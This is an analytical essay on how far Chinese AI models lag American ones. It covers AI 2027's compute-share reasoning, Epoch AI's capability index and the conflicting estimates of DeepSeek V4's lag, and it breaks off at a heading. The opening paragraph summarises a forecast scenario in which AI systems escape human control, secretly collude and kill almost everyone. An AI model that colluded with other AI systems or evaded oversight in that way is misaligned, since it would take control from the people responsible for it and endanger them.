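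In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses because his side is winning. Both countries lose control of their AI systems, which make a secret deal with each other and kill almost everyone in 2030.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, down from 70-fold with Agent-4. By December, DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's. Meanwhile, the US government has merged OpenBrain's main American rivals into it, which raises its share of world compute to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. OpenBrain then slowly pulls ahead again. In February 2028, its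 AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

The smallest lags in the story result from the theft and from OpenBrain's decision to slow down, not from better research by DeepCent.

### What a month of lag is worth

The speed-ups in the scenario refer to what the authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. Once the multiplier is large, a month of calendar lag stands for many months of research. The amount of research separating the two sides is then:

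progress lag = calendar lag × the leader's average multiplier during that time

Dean gave multipliers for both companies at six dates. The last column of the table shows what a six-month lag would represent at five of those dates, assuming the multiplier grows at a constant percentage rate between consecutive dates.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Human-paced research in a six-month lag |
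|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 11 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 17 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | nearly 5 years |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | about 90 years |

In AI 2027, DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 equals about nine months of human-paced research, and its two-month lag in August 2027 equals about 34 months. Its calendar lag has fallen by two-thirds, but it is about four times as far behind in research. In the race ending, its three-month lag in November 2027 equals more than 30 years of human-paced research.

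RAND reported that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, DeepCent's lag means it would need about twice as much compute as OpenBrain to train an equally good model in mid-2026, and about 20 times as much in August 2027.

The lag is also longer than two months when measured by the time DeepCent would need to reach OpenBrain's current level. At ten times human pace, DeepCent would take almost three and a half months to do the research that OpenBrain did in the last two.

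The multiplier overstates the change in some ways. It applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress, while the chip supply grows at its usual pace. On that basis, the two months of August 2027 represent about a year and a half of ordinary progress. The authors also expect very fast research to run into diminishing returns and physical limits, so the 90 years should not be taken literally.

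The multipliers are guesses, and they vary between the scenario's supplements. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives an average of 50 for the third quarter of 2027 and 2,000 for the fourth, about twice the figures in the table. The multiplier for the first AI that codes better than any human is 4 in the story and 5 in AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require. The AI might choose experiments that are ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the speed-up needs all four. By December 2025, AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also expected smaller speed-ups before AI fully automates coding (*AI Futures Model*,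 2025).

Smaller multipliers would reduce the effect but not remove it. With a multiplier of 3, a two-month lag equals six months of human-paced research. Judging the danger of a pause from a lag in months therefore also requires stating how fast the leader is moving at the time.

### Five times the chips, or twice

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. AI Futures Project's blog post *Why America Wins* replied to them and restated the lag as three to six months through 2028. That doesn't quite match the scenario, where the lag is two months in the autumn of 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, zero in December.

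AI 2027 answered its critics by pointing to the American lead in compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. It also tentatively estimated that export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. According to public reports, those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025.

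*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found the same split, with 75 per cent of computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *AI 2027* gives China only 12 per cent, so a ratio of five to one may understate the US lead in computing power.

If the United States has five times the compute, China might seem likely to be much more than six months behind. The authors' explanation is that what matters is the compute in a single project, and both countries divide theirs among many companies and uses. They put Google at about 15 per cent of the world total, OpenAI at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek at barely 1 per cent. In their forecast China pools 10 of its 15 percentage points in one national project by 2027, while the leading American company rises to between 15 and 20 per cent without any merger. The ratio between the two projects is then:

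15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 at the low end, and 20 ÷ 10 = 2 at the high end

The AI Futures Project considers these assumptions generous to China. The assumptions are that the United States enforces its export controls badly and hardly centralises at all, while China centralises almost completely within about a year. If any of them is wrong, the American lead grows.

Later evidence suggests that computing power in both countries was initially more spread out than the forecast requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. With less than a quarter of the total split among three companies, a typical one would have to roughly double its share to reach 15 per cent.

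China was further from the forecast. In *AI 2027*, China's central site has enough power for the world's largest AI cluster by mid-2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. This figure doesn't measure how much compute a national project could pool from many sites, but it gives no sign of the concentration that *AI 2027* assumed.

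### From a compute ratio to a number of months

The authors do not explain how a compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 turns into a lag of three to six months. The simplest way to fill in the step is to ask how long ago the leader had as much compute as the follower has now:

lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year and the world's total 2.25-fold. If the company's share of the total stayed constant, its compute would also grow 2.25-fold a year.

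Better algorithms shorten the lag if both sides have them, because a few months ago the leader had worse algorithms as well as less compute. At RAND's rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Lag at a ratio of 1.5 | Lag at a ratio of 2 | Lag at a ratio of 5 to 10 |
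|---|---|---|---|---|
| the world's compute | 2.25-fold | 6 months | 10 months | 24–34 months |
| the leading company's compute | 3.4-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 16–23 months |
| the leading company's compute, plus algorithms that both sides share | 9.6-fold | 2 months | 4 months | 9–12 months |

Ratios of 1.5 and 2 give lags of two to ten months, which includes the authors' range of three to six. Their range is therefore plausible, but it does not follow from the compute shares alone, because the same shares are also consistent with a lag of two months or of ten.

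The last column, which compares OpenAI's 5 to 10 per cent of world compute with DeepSeek's 1 per cent, using AI 2027's figures, is a bigger problem for the argument. By the formula, DeepSeek should have been 9 to 12 months behind even with shared algorithms. But R1 came out one to four months after o1, and AI 2027 settled on an internal lag of about six months for a similar company. If a compute ratio of 5 to 10 goes with a six-month lag, the same formula gives a lag of only one to three months for a ratio of 1.5 to 2. China should then come much closer once it pools its chips, even if it steals nothing.

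AI 2027 could reply, as Amodei had, that R1 came at an unusual moment when catching up was cheap. A follower also has the advantage of learning from what the leader publishes. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that the lag depends on much besides compute.

Dean expected the leading company to spend 40 per cent of its compute on training runs until the end of 2026 and about 20 per cent by late 2027, with more going to experiments. A rival with half the compute could match the later training runs by spending 40 per cent of its own, but it would have much less left for experiments, which would put it at a disadvantage later.

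The scenario's numbers also show a loose connection between compute and research speed. In August 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and does research 2.5 times as fast. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, it has five times the compute, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent down, but OpenBrain is only a third faster. The safer design of OpenBrain's models, which slows them down, can explain some of this. The result still fits poorly with the scenario authors' claim in *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

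### Leaks, DeepSeek's costs and talent

China could make up for fewer chips with better algorithms. The AI Futures Project gave three reasons to doubt that it would.

AI 2027's first reason is that algorithms leak. Companies read one another's papers, query one another's models and hire away researchers, which is why all the big developers are within about a year of each other. Strict security would slow the leaks but also drive researchers away, so AI 2027 predicted that some leaking would continue through 2027 and 2028.

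In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same leaks, that stopping them mattered much more than controlling chip exports. The two views differ less than they seem to, because chips decide the race if algorithms leak freely to both sides, but algorithms would become the main advantage if the leading labs could keep theirs secret. In *AI 2027*, American security improves just as AI begins to do most of the research, so by late 2027 the scenario is moving closer to the conditions in which Aschenbrenner's view holds, and compute shares become a worse guide to the lag.

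AI 2027's second reason is that the United States is probably ahead on algorithms anyway. R1 had suggested otherwise because it was so cheap for its quality. But AI 2027 argues that DeepSeek's real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early reports, and that the company bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect. It adds that Western models released at about the same time offered better performance for their price.

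The cost comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two figures measure different things. The $6 million was the cost of renting chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, while the $1.6 billion was an outside estimate of what the company had spent on all its servers. The larger figure shows that DeepSeek was not a tiny operation, but it is little evidence about whose algorithms were better because it doesn't show that V3 was expensive to train. The comparison with Western models is more direct evidence on that question.

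Their third reason concerns talent. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, though the United States attracts researchers from around the world. For the sake of argument, the authors granted China a talent advantage of two to four times, but claimed that this advantage "barely even registers". In their model of AI research, 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold, because they have too little compute to test their ideas.

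But a larger talent pool could still matter under the same model, in which 1,000 times the talent speeds up research 25-fold. If every doubling of talent helps by the same proportion, twice the talent would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent about 1.9 times as fast. That could offset an American compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. The effect of numbers alone is probably smaller, since some of the 25-fold gain comes from the researchers' quality.

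The authors also pointed out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that extra compute is worth more to it than extra researchers. This is better evidence for their view, although Dean estimated that OpenAI used a third of its compute in 2024 to serve customers.

### Chinese chips, Taiwan and the 2030s

The LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objected that the scenario's compute forecast "basically completely ignores China" as a chipmaker. Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its AI chips, on 10 April 2025, a week after *AI 2027* came out. A commenter agreed that, cost aside, such systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years.

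The objection is partly right, because the chip production section of Dean's forecast deals almost entirely with Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers. But Dean does cover Chinese chips later, when he estimates how the world's compute is divided, and he puts them about three years behind Nvidia's.

The AI Futures Project replied to the point about CloudMatrix that Huawei's system needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that its chips come from Taiwan and its memory from South Korea. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was trying to replace the Taiwanese chips, but its process gave lower yields and worse performance. SMIC also lacked extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can make. The project therefore expected China to still depend partly on smuggling in 2027 and 2028.

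AI 2027 did not expect electricity to help China much by then either. China can build power stations faster than the United States, but it needs the extra power only once it has the chips to use it.

One reader asked why the scenario had no Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026, since an invasion would make the future too uncertain to forecast. In the story, TSMC in Taiwan still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in August 2027, so an invasion could destroy the advantage the whole argument depends on. Chinese hawks urge an attack, but China does not launch one. The same reader wondered whether American deportations might scare off foreign researchers, whom the authors had counted as an American strength.

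The AI Futures Project's most important concession was that if AI does not begin to speed up its own development until the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position". The project thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the export controls were poorly enforced, and that strict enforcement could delay this to the late 2030s. It expected the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 under weak controls and to last beyond 2035 under strict ones. It would have preferred an agreement between the two countries to a race, but told readers who cared about winning that nothing mattered more than enforcing the controls.

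This concession matters more than its brief mention in the post suggests. The lag of three to six months comes from a scenario whose decisive period is 2027 and 2028, but the authors' median forecasts were later than that from the start. According to the AI Futures Project, the model they published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous one did. Each year of delay gives China more time to build its own chips, and makes the title *Why America Wins* harder to defend on the authors' own reasoning.

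## Epoch AI measures an average lag of seven months, October 2025 to May 2026

Most estimates of the lag from the first half of 2025 were judgements, including the six months in *AI 2027*. Recorded Future had a data series, but it was based on user votes and ended in March 2025. In autumn 2025 Epoch AI launched the ECI, which rates models on a single capability scale, so anyone could look up when American models had first reached the latest Chinese model's score.

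By the end of May 2026, Epoch had used the index to estimate China's average lag once, at seven months, and the average lag of open-weight models twice, at three and four months. The estimates differ partly because open-weight models are not the same group as Chinese ones, and partly because Epoch used different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

### From many benchmarks to one number

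A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100 per cent, and a test can go from too hard to too easy within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* how to combine many tests into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers are co-authors, but Epoch alone owns the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

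The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model one number, its capability, which is the ECI score. It gives each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is then:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This curve has the same shape as the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

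| Model's capability | Predicted score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Predicted score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch has to infer capability, difficulty and slope from the published scores. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

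The method depends on overlap between tests. Suppose one model has scored 39 per cent on WeirdML and another 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, and neither has taken the other's test. If enough other models have taken both, Epoch can use their results to work out how difficult each test is and how steep its curve is. In this example the tests are equally difficult, and the formula puts the first model at 140 and the second at 150. In practice Epoch requires results from at least four benchmarks to score a model.

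Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its *FAQ*, it compares the index with measurements by METR, a group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. When the index came out, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length.

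Epoch calculated the confidence intervals for all the estimates below using a technique called the bootstrap. It drew a new set of results at random from the old set, so that some scores appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted its statistical model again. It repeated this many times, and the middle 90 per cent of the capability estimates for each AI model made up that model's interval. Epoch has since changed to a Bayesian fit, which gives a probability distribution for each AI model directly. CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, has used a similar method.

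### Seven months on average, 14 at most

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using data up to December 2025. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, counting Google DeepMind's models, which its table lists under both the United States and Britain. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

This is a benchmark-parity lag. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and measured the time since the leading American model was last no better, then averaged the results over all the days. It treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. A long wait for a new Chinese record therefore raises the average, even if the eventual record is impressive.

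Applied literally, this rule would put R1 only about a month behind on the day of its release, because o1-mini led the index until o1 came out in December 2024. The published minimum is four months, so the actual calculation must differ in some way from the description, and readers can't rebuild the series from the description alone.

The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with it in May 2024, but only because of the one-point tolerance. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, DeepSeek-V2 scores 125.5 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. Both dates are uncertain because GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133.

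GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When DeepSeek-V2 came out, the American frontier was still less than two points above it.

### DeepSeek-V3.2, counted two ways

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from that month. The first American models to score at least that high were OpenAI's o4-mini (144.9) and o3 (146.8), both released on 16 April 2025. By this comparison, the lag is 229 days, or 7.5 months, which is close to Epoch's average.

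Matching V3.2 instead to the next weaker American leader, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 144.0, makes little difference. That model came out one to three weeks before o3, so the lag would be about eight months. For R1, the same choice changed the lag from one month to four, because the American frontier had jumped sharply between o1-mini and o1.

The other way is to convert the score gap into months. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released ten days after V3.2, scored 152.0, or 7.4 points more. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the frontier, this gap is worth:

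7.4 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 = 6.4 months

The two results are about a month apart, but the second depends on which American model is used for comparison. On the day V3.2 came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 154.0. V3.2 trailed it by 9.4 points, which converts to eight months.

Epoch also refits all its scores whenever it adds new results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The table shows the same calculation with data from September 2026.

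| | Data from December 2025 | Data from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2's score | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| First American model to score as much | o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 |
| **Lag by matching** | **7.5 months** | **7.5 months** |
| Score gap to GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.4 points | 8.6 points |
| The same gap at 14 points a year | 6.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Score gap to Gemini 3 Pro | 9.4 points | 6.6 points |
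| The same gap at 14 points a year | 8.0 months | 5.6 months |

GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro swapped places between the two versions, and the converted lags changed by one to two and a half months. The matched lag did not change, because V3.2 gained almost two points and narrowly passed o4-mini but still scored below o3, which was released on the same day as o4-mini.

The matched lag is less certain than it looks. In the December data, V3.2's interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. If its true score were at the bottom, the first American model to match it would be o1, from December 2024, and the lag would be 11.5 months. At the top, it would be o3-pro, from June 2025, and the lag would be 5.7 months. This range of lags is probably too wide, because the scores of models given the same tests tend to rise and fall together when Epoch refits them.

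### Open-weight models are a different group

Epoch's two other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was seven points, with an interval from 0 to 14. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a score gap of eight points, with an interval from 7 to 11 points.

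The two estimates are weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, though Epoch described the newer gap as slightly larger. The October estimate averaged the lag over all the scores both groups had reached, while the May estimate averaged it over days. Four months is also well inside the October estimate's interval.

Both numbers need some care as estimates of China's lag, because the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model are not always the same. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini appeared in September. The open-weight lag was therefore zero for those seven weeks, while the best Chinese models were more than four points behind. In the December 2025 data, the best Chinese model by a very small margin was Qwen3-Max, whose weights Alibaba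 kept closed.

By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models were largely the same. Epoch AI wrote that the gap between the US and China closely resembles the gap between closed and open models. But over mostly the same years, it measured an average gap of seven months between the countries and three months between closed and open models.

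Llama explains part of that difference, and the rules for matching probably explain much of the rest. The open-weight comparison required only that the gap in scores not be statistically significant, rather than a score within one point. Many intervals are at least ten points wide, especially for models from 2023 and 2024, so an open model could be several points behind and still count as having caught up.

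### Why eight points can be four months or seven

The same rule explains the odd result for 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise eight points, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

Epoch compared the open model's score with each earlier leader's within the same bootstrap refit, to account for the scores moving together. It counted the open model as having plausibly caught up with a leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. That is a low threshold, since the open model can score lower in 19 refits out of 20 and still pass.

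The lag for Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, depends heavily on which score differences count as significant. It was the best open-weight model when it came out on 20 April 2026, with 151.6 points in the data Epoch used. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from 18 November 2025, so a strict count gives a lag of five months. If Gemini 3 Pro's lead is too small to be significant under the test, the count starts with the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), and the lag is 4.3 months. If GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is also too small, the count starts with the models of 5 February 2026 and the lag is less than two and a half months.

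Epoch's average lag is six months if a strict count is used throughout. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is seven points, which accounts for most of the eight-point gap. The looser test gives four months, which is fewer than five points, so it in effect ignores about three points of the gap.

A different estimate of the rate of progress could explain the remaining difference between six months and almost seven. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a slightly faster rate for the frontier since April 2024, 15.5 points a year, with an interval from 13 to 18. At that rate, the frontier gains eight points in 6.2 months.

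Six months is the better estimate of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in early 2026. The four-month figure is closer to a lower bound, because it is the age of the newest closed model that an open model might match if errors in the scores favour the open model.

### What the index leaves out

In Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the group explained that it prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier. Several Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, have no score in the December 2025 data. Qwen3-Max has a score, but its interval is more than 13 points wide, equivalent to nearly a year of progress at the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the open-weight gap probably looked larger than it was because the group could not yet score some of the newest open models.

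Tuning to benchmarks may have the opposite effect, making the index understate the Chinese lag. A developer can train a model to do well on well-known tests without improving it as much at other tasks, and can publish only its best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not of tuning. It cited evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to public ones.

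A single number also leaves out differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did the reverse. A country with an average lag of seven months could be three months behind in one skill and a year behind in another.

The index doesn't account for cost either. R1 performed about as well as o1 at a twenty-seventh of the price, but only its performance affects its score. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 16 times as much training compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek did for V3.2, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. A lab with a worse method and a lab with a smaller budget can have the same ECI score, but the second would catch up much faster if it got more chips.

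The index also leaves out unreleased models, and Epoch gave this as a second reason why its open-weight estimate may be too low.

### The lag grew after R1

Epoch's scores can show whether China caught up after R1, but the published averages cannot, because they combine several years or cover only a few months. The table gives the lag on six days when a new Chinese model set a national record. It uses the September 2026 data and measures the lag to Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, as in the earlier calculation for R1.

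| Date | Best Chinese model | Score gap to the American leader | Lag behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 points | 2.2 months |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 2.7 points | 4.1 months |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.6 points | 6.9 months |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 points | 7.3 months |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 7.6 points | 7.6 months |
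| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 points | 6.4 months |

The lag roughly tripled between January and December 2025 and then stayed at six to eight months. The score gap kept growing slowly. These are all days on which China had just improved, so the lag on an ordinary day was longer. R1 was the low point, and anyone who took it as the start of a steady narrowing would have been wrong for at least the next 16 months. (Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026, belongs to a later stage.)

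METR's measurements, which Epoch AI reproduced alongside its own, support the same conclusion. R1 could complete tasks that take a person about 27 minutes, which an American model had first done three months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, could complete 54-minute tasks, which an American model had first done more than eight months earlier. The uncertainty intervals are wide, from 25 to 98 minutes for Kimi, but METR's tasks are a different kind of test from most in the index.

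The growing lag fits Amodei's argument that R1 came at a brief moment when catching up was cheap. But the scores can't show whether higher spending on reinforcement learning caused the growth, and the lag stopped growing around the end of 2025.

### Hassabis says "a matter of months"

Experts continued to give their own estimates after a measured series became available. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected a year or two before. *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) dates the podcast to 16 January 2026. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quoted his estimate: "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point."

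Hassabis gave no number in either his earlier estimate or his revised one. "A matter of months" fits Epoch's minimum lag of four months, its average of seven and arguably its maximum of 14. He did not say how he arrived at this estimate, and he runs a company that competes with the Chinese labs.

On the day of the podcast, no Chinese model had scored higher than o3, which was nine months old. Two years earlier, the best Chinese models had not matched GPT-4, which was then ten months old. By this measure, the lag had hardly shrunk in two years. Eleven days after the podcast, Kimi K2.5 beat o3, and the next American model to match was GPT-5, which was less than six months old. Hassabis's phrase was vague enough to be accurate on both days.

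Hassabis was more definite in saying that Chinese companies had shown they could catch up but had not shown they could "innovate something new beyond the frontier". The index gives this some support, since no Chinese model had led it at any time since 2023. But he was talking about ideas on the scale of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and having such an idea is neither necessary nor sufficient for leading the index.

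## One model, several lags: DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026

Epoch's averages cover dozens of models, which makes it hard to see how much of a lag comes from the method. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer case because two organisations estimated its lag within about a week of each other. DeepSeek released a preview in late April 2026 and estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. On 1 May, CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek's own scores implied a lag of two months.

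News reports that April also cited Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, which put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. The figure is a difference in scores, not a lag in time, and it concerns a model that predates V4 and comes from a company other than DeepSeek.

| | DeepSeek | CAISI | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 3–6 months | about 8 months | 2.7% |
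| Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview |
| American models compared | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 for the lag; GPT-5.5 and others for scores | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Evidence | reasoning tests | nine tests in five domains | votes by users of Arena |
| Who produced the scores | mostly DeepSeek | CAISI | Arena |
| Non-public tests | one programming test | two | none |

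### DeepSeek's three to six months

In the model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company concluded that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It estimated this benchmark-parity lag by placing the model between two generations of American models.

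When V4 came out, GPT-5.4 was about two months old, GPT-5.2 was four and a half months old, and Gemini 3 Pro was five. Comparing release dates therefore gives a lag of two to five months, and DeepSeek did not explain why its own range is three to six months. CAISI's figure of two months comes from the upper end of the same comparison, because it judged from DeepSeek's data that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

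DeepSeek's main table compares V4 with three American and two Chinese models on 22 measures. V4 comes first on three, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. The results described as "slightly short" vary widely. V4 beats GPT-5.4 by 12 points on Apex Shortlist, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and loses to it by 16 points on the harder Apex set. The table leaves out GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models that V4 is supposed to have overtaken.

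The estimate of three to six months applies only to reasoning. For programming work, DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from its own engineers and kept 30 as a test. V4 solved 67 per cent of them, against 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 is one task. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old by then and Opus 4.5 was five, so the test suggests a lag of five to seven months.

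A developer that tests its own model makes many small choices that can affect the scores a good deal. DeepSeek gave V4 a special mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof as well as an answer, to draw out deeper reasoning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the developer's recommended prompt. DeepSeek also ran the programming tests in software it had built itself and chose which tests to publish. Other developers make such choices too, and Stanford HAI noted that outside testers have repeatedly found models doing worse than their developers reported.

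### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI ran V4 on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after first reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that its setup worked. It had committed to a list of tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests were not public. One was the "semi-private" set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language.

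| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real code) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
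| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **All** | **combined rating** | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

In mathematics, V4 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on average and ahead of Opus 4.6. It was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 39 points behind it on the hacking challenges.

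CAISI calculates the combined rating using item response theory, as Epoch does for its index, but CAISI fits a difficulty for each task, while Epoch fits a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The ratings use the same scale as Chatbot Arena's, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 makes its odds of solving a task 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 76 per cent.

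To convert the rating into a lag in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at V4's level and found GPT-5, from August 2025. It also plotted the ratings of 35 models, using 16 tests in all, and drew a trend line through each country's best models. The American line was roughly eight months ahead. CAISI compared only publicly released models, which excluded Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, and its text does not say that the gap is widening. Many readers, however, concluded from its chart that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had found a widening gap, and so did Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models.

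The score gap can widen while the lag stays steady if the leader speeds up. V4 is 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released in late April. The release of GPT-5.5 widened the score gap but did not change the benchmark-parity lag. The Decoder preferred the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where the gap between the countries has stayed about the same.

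### Three tests make most of the difference

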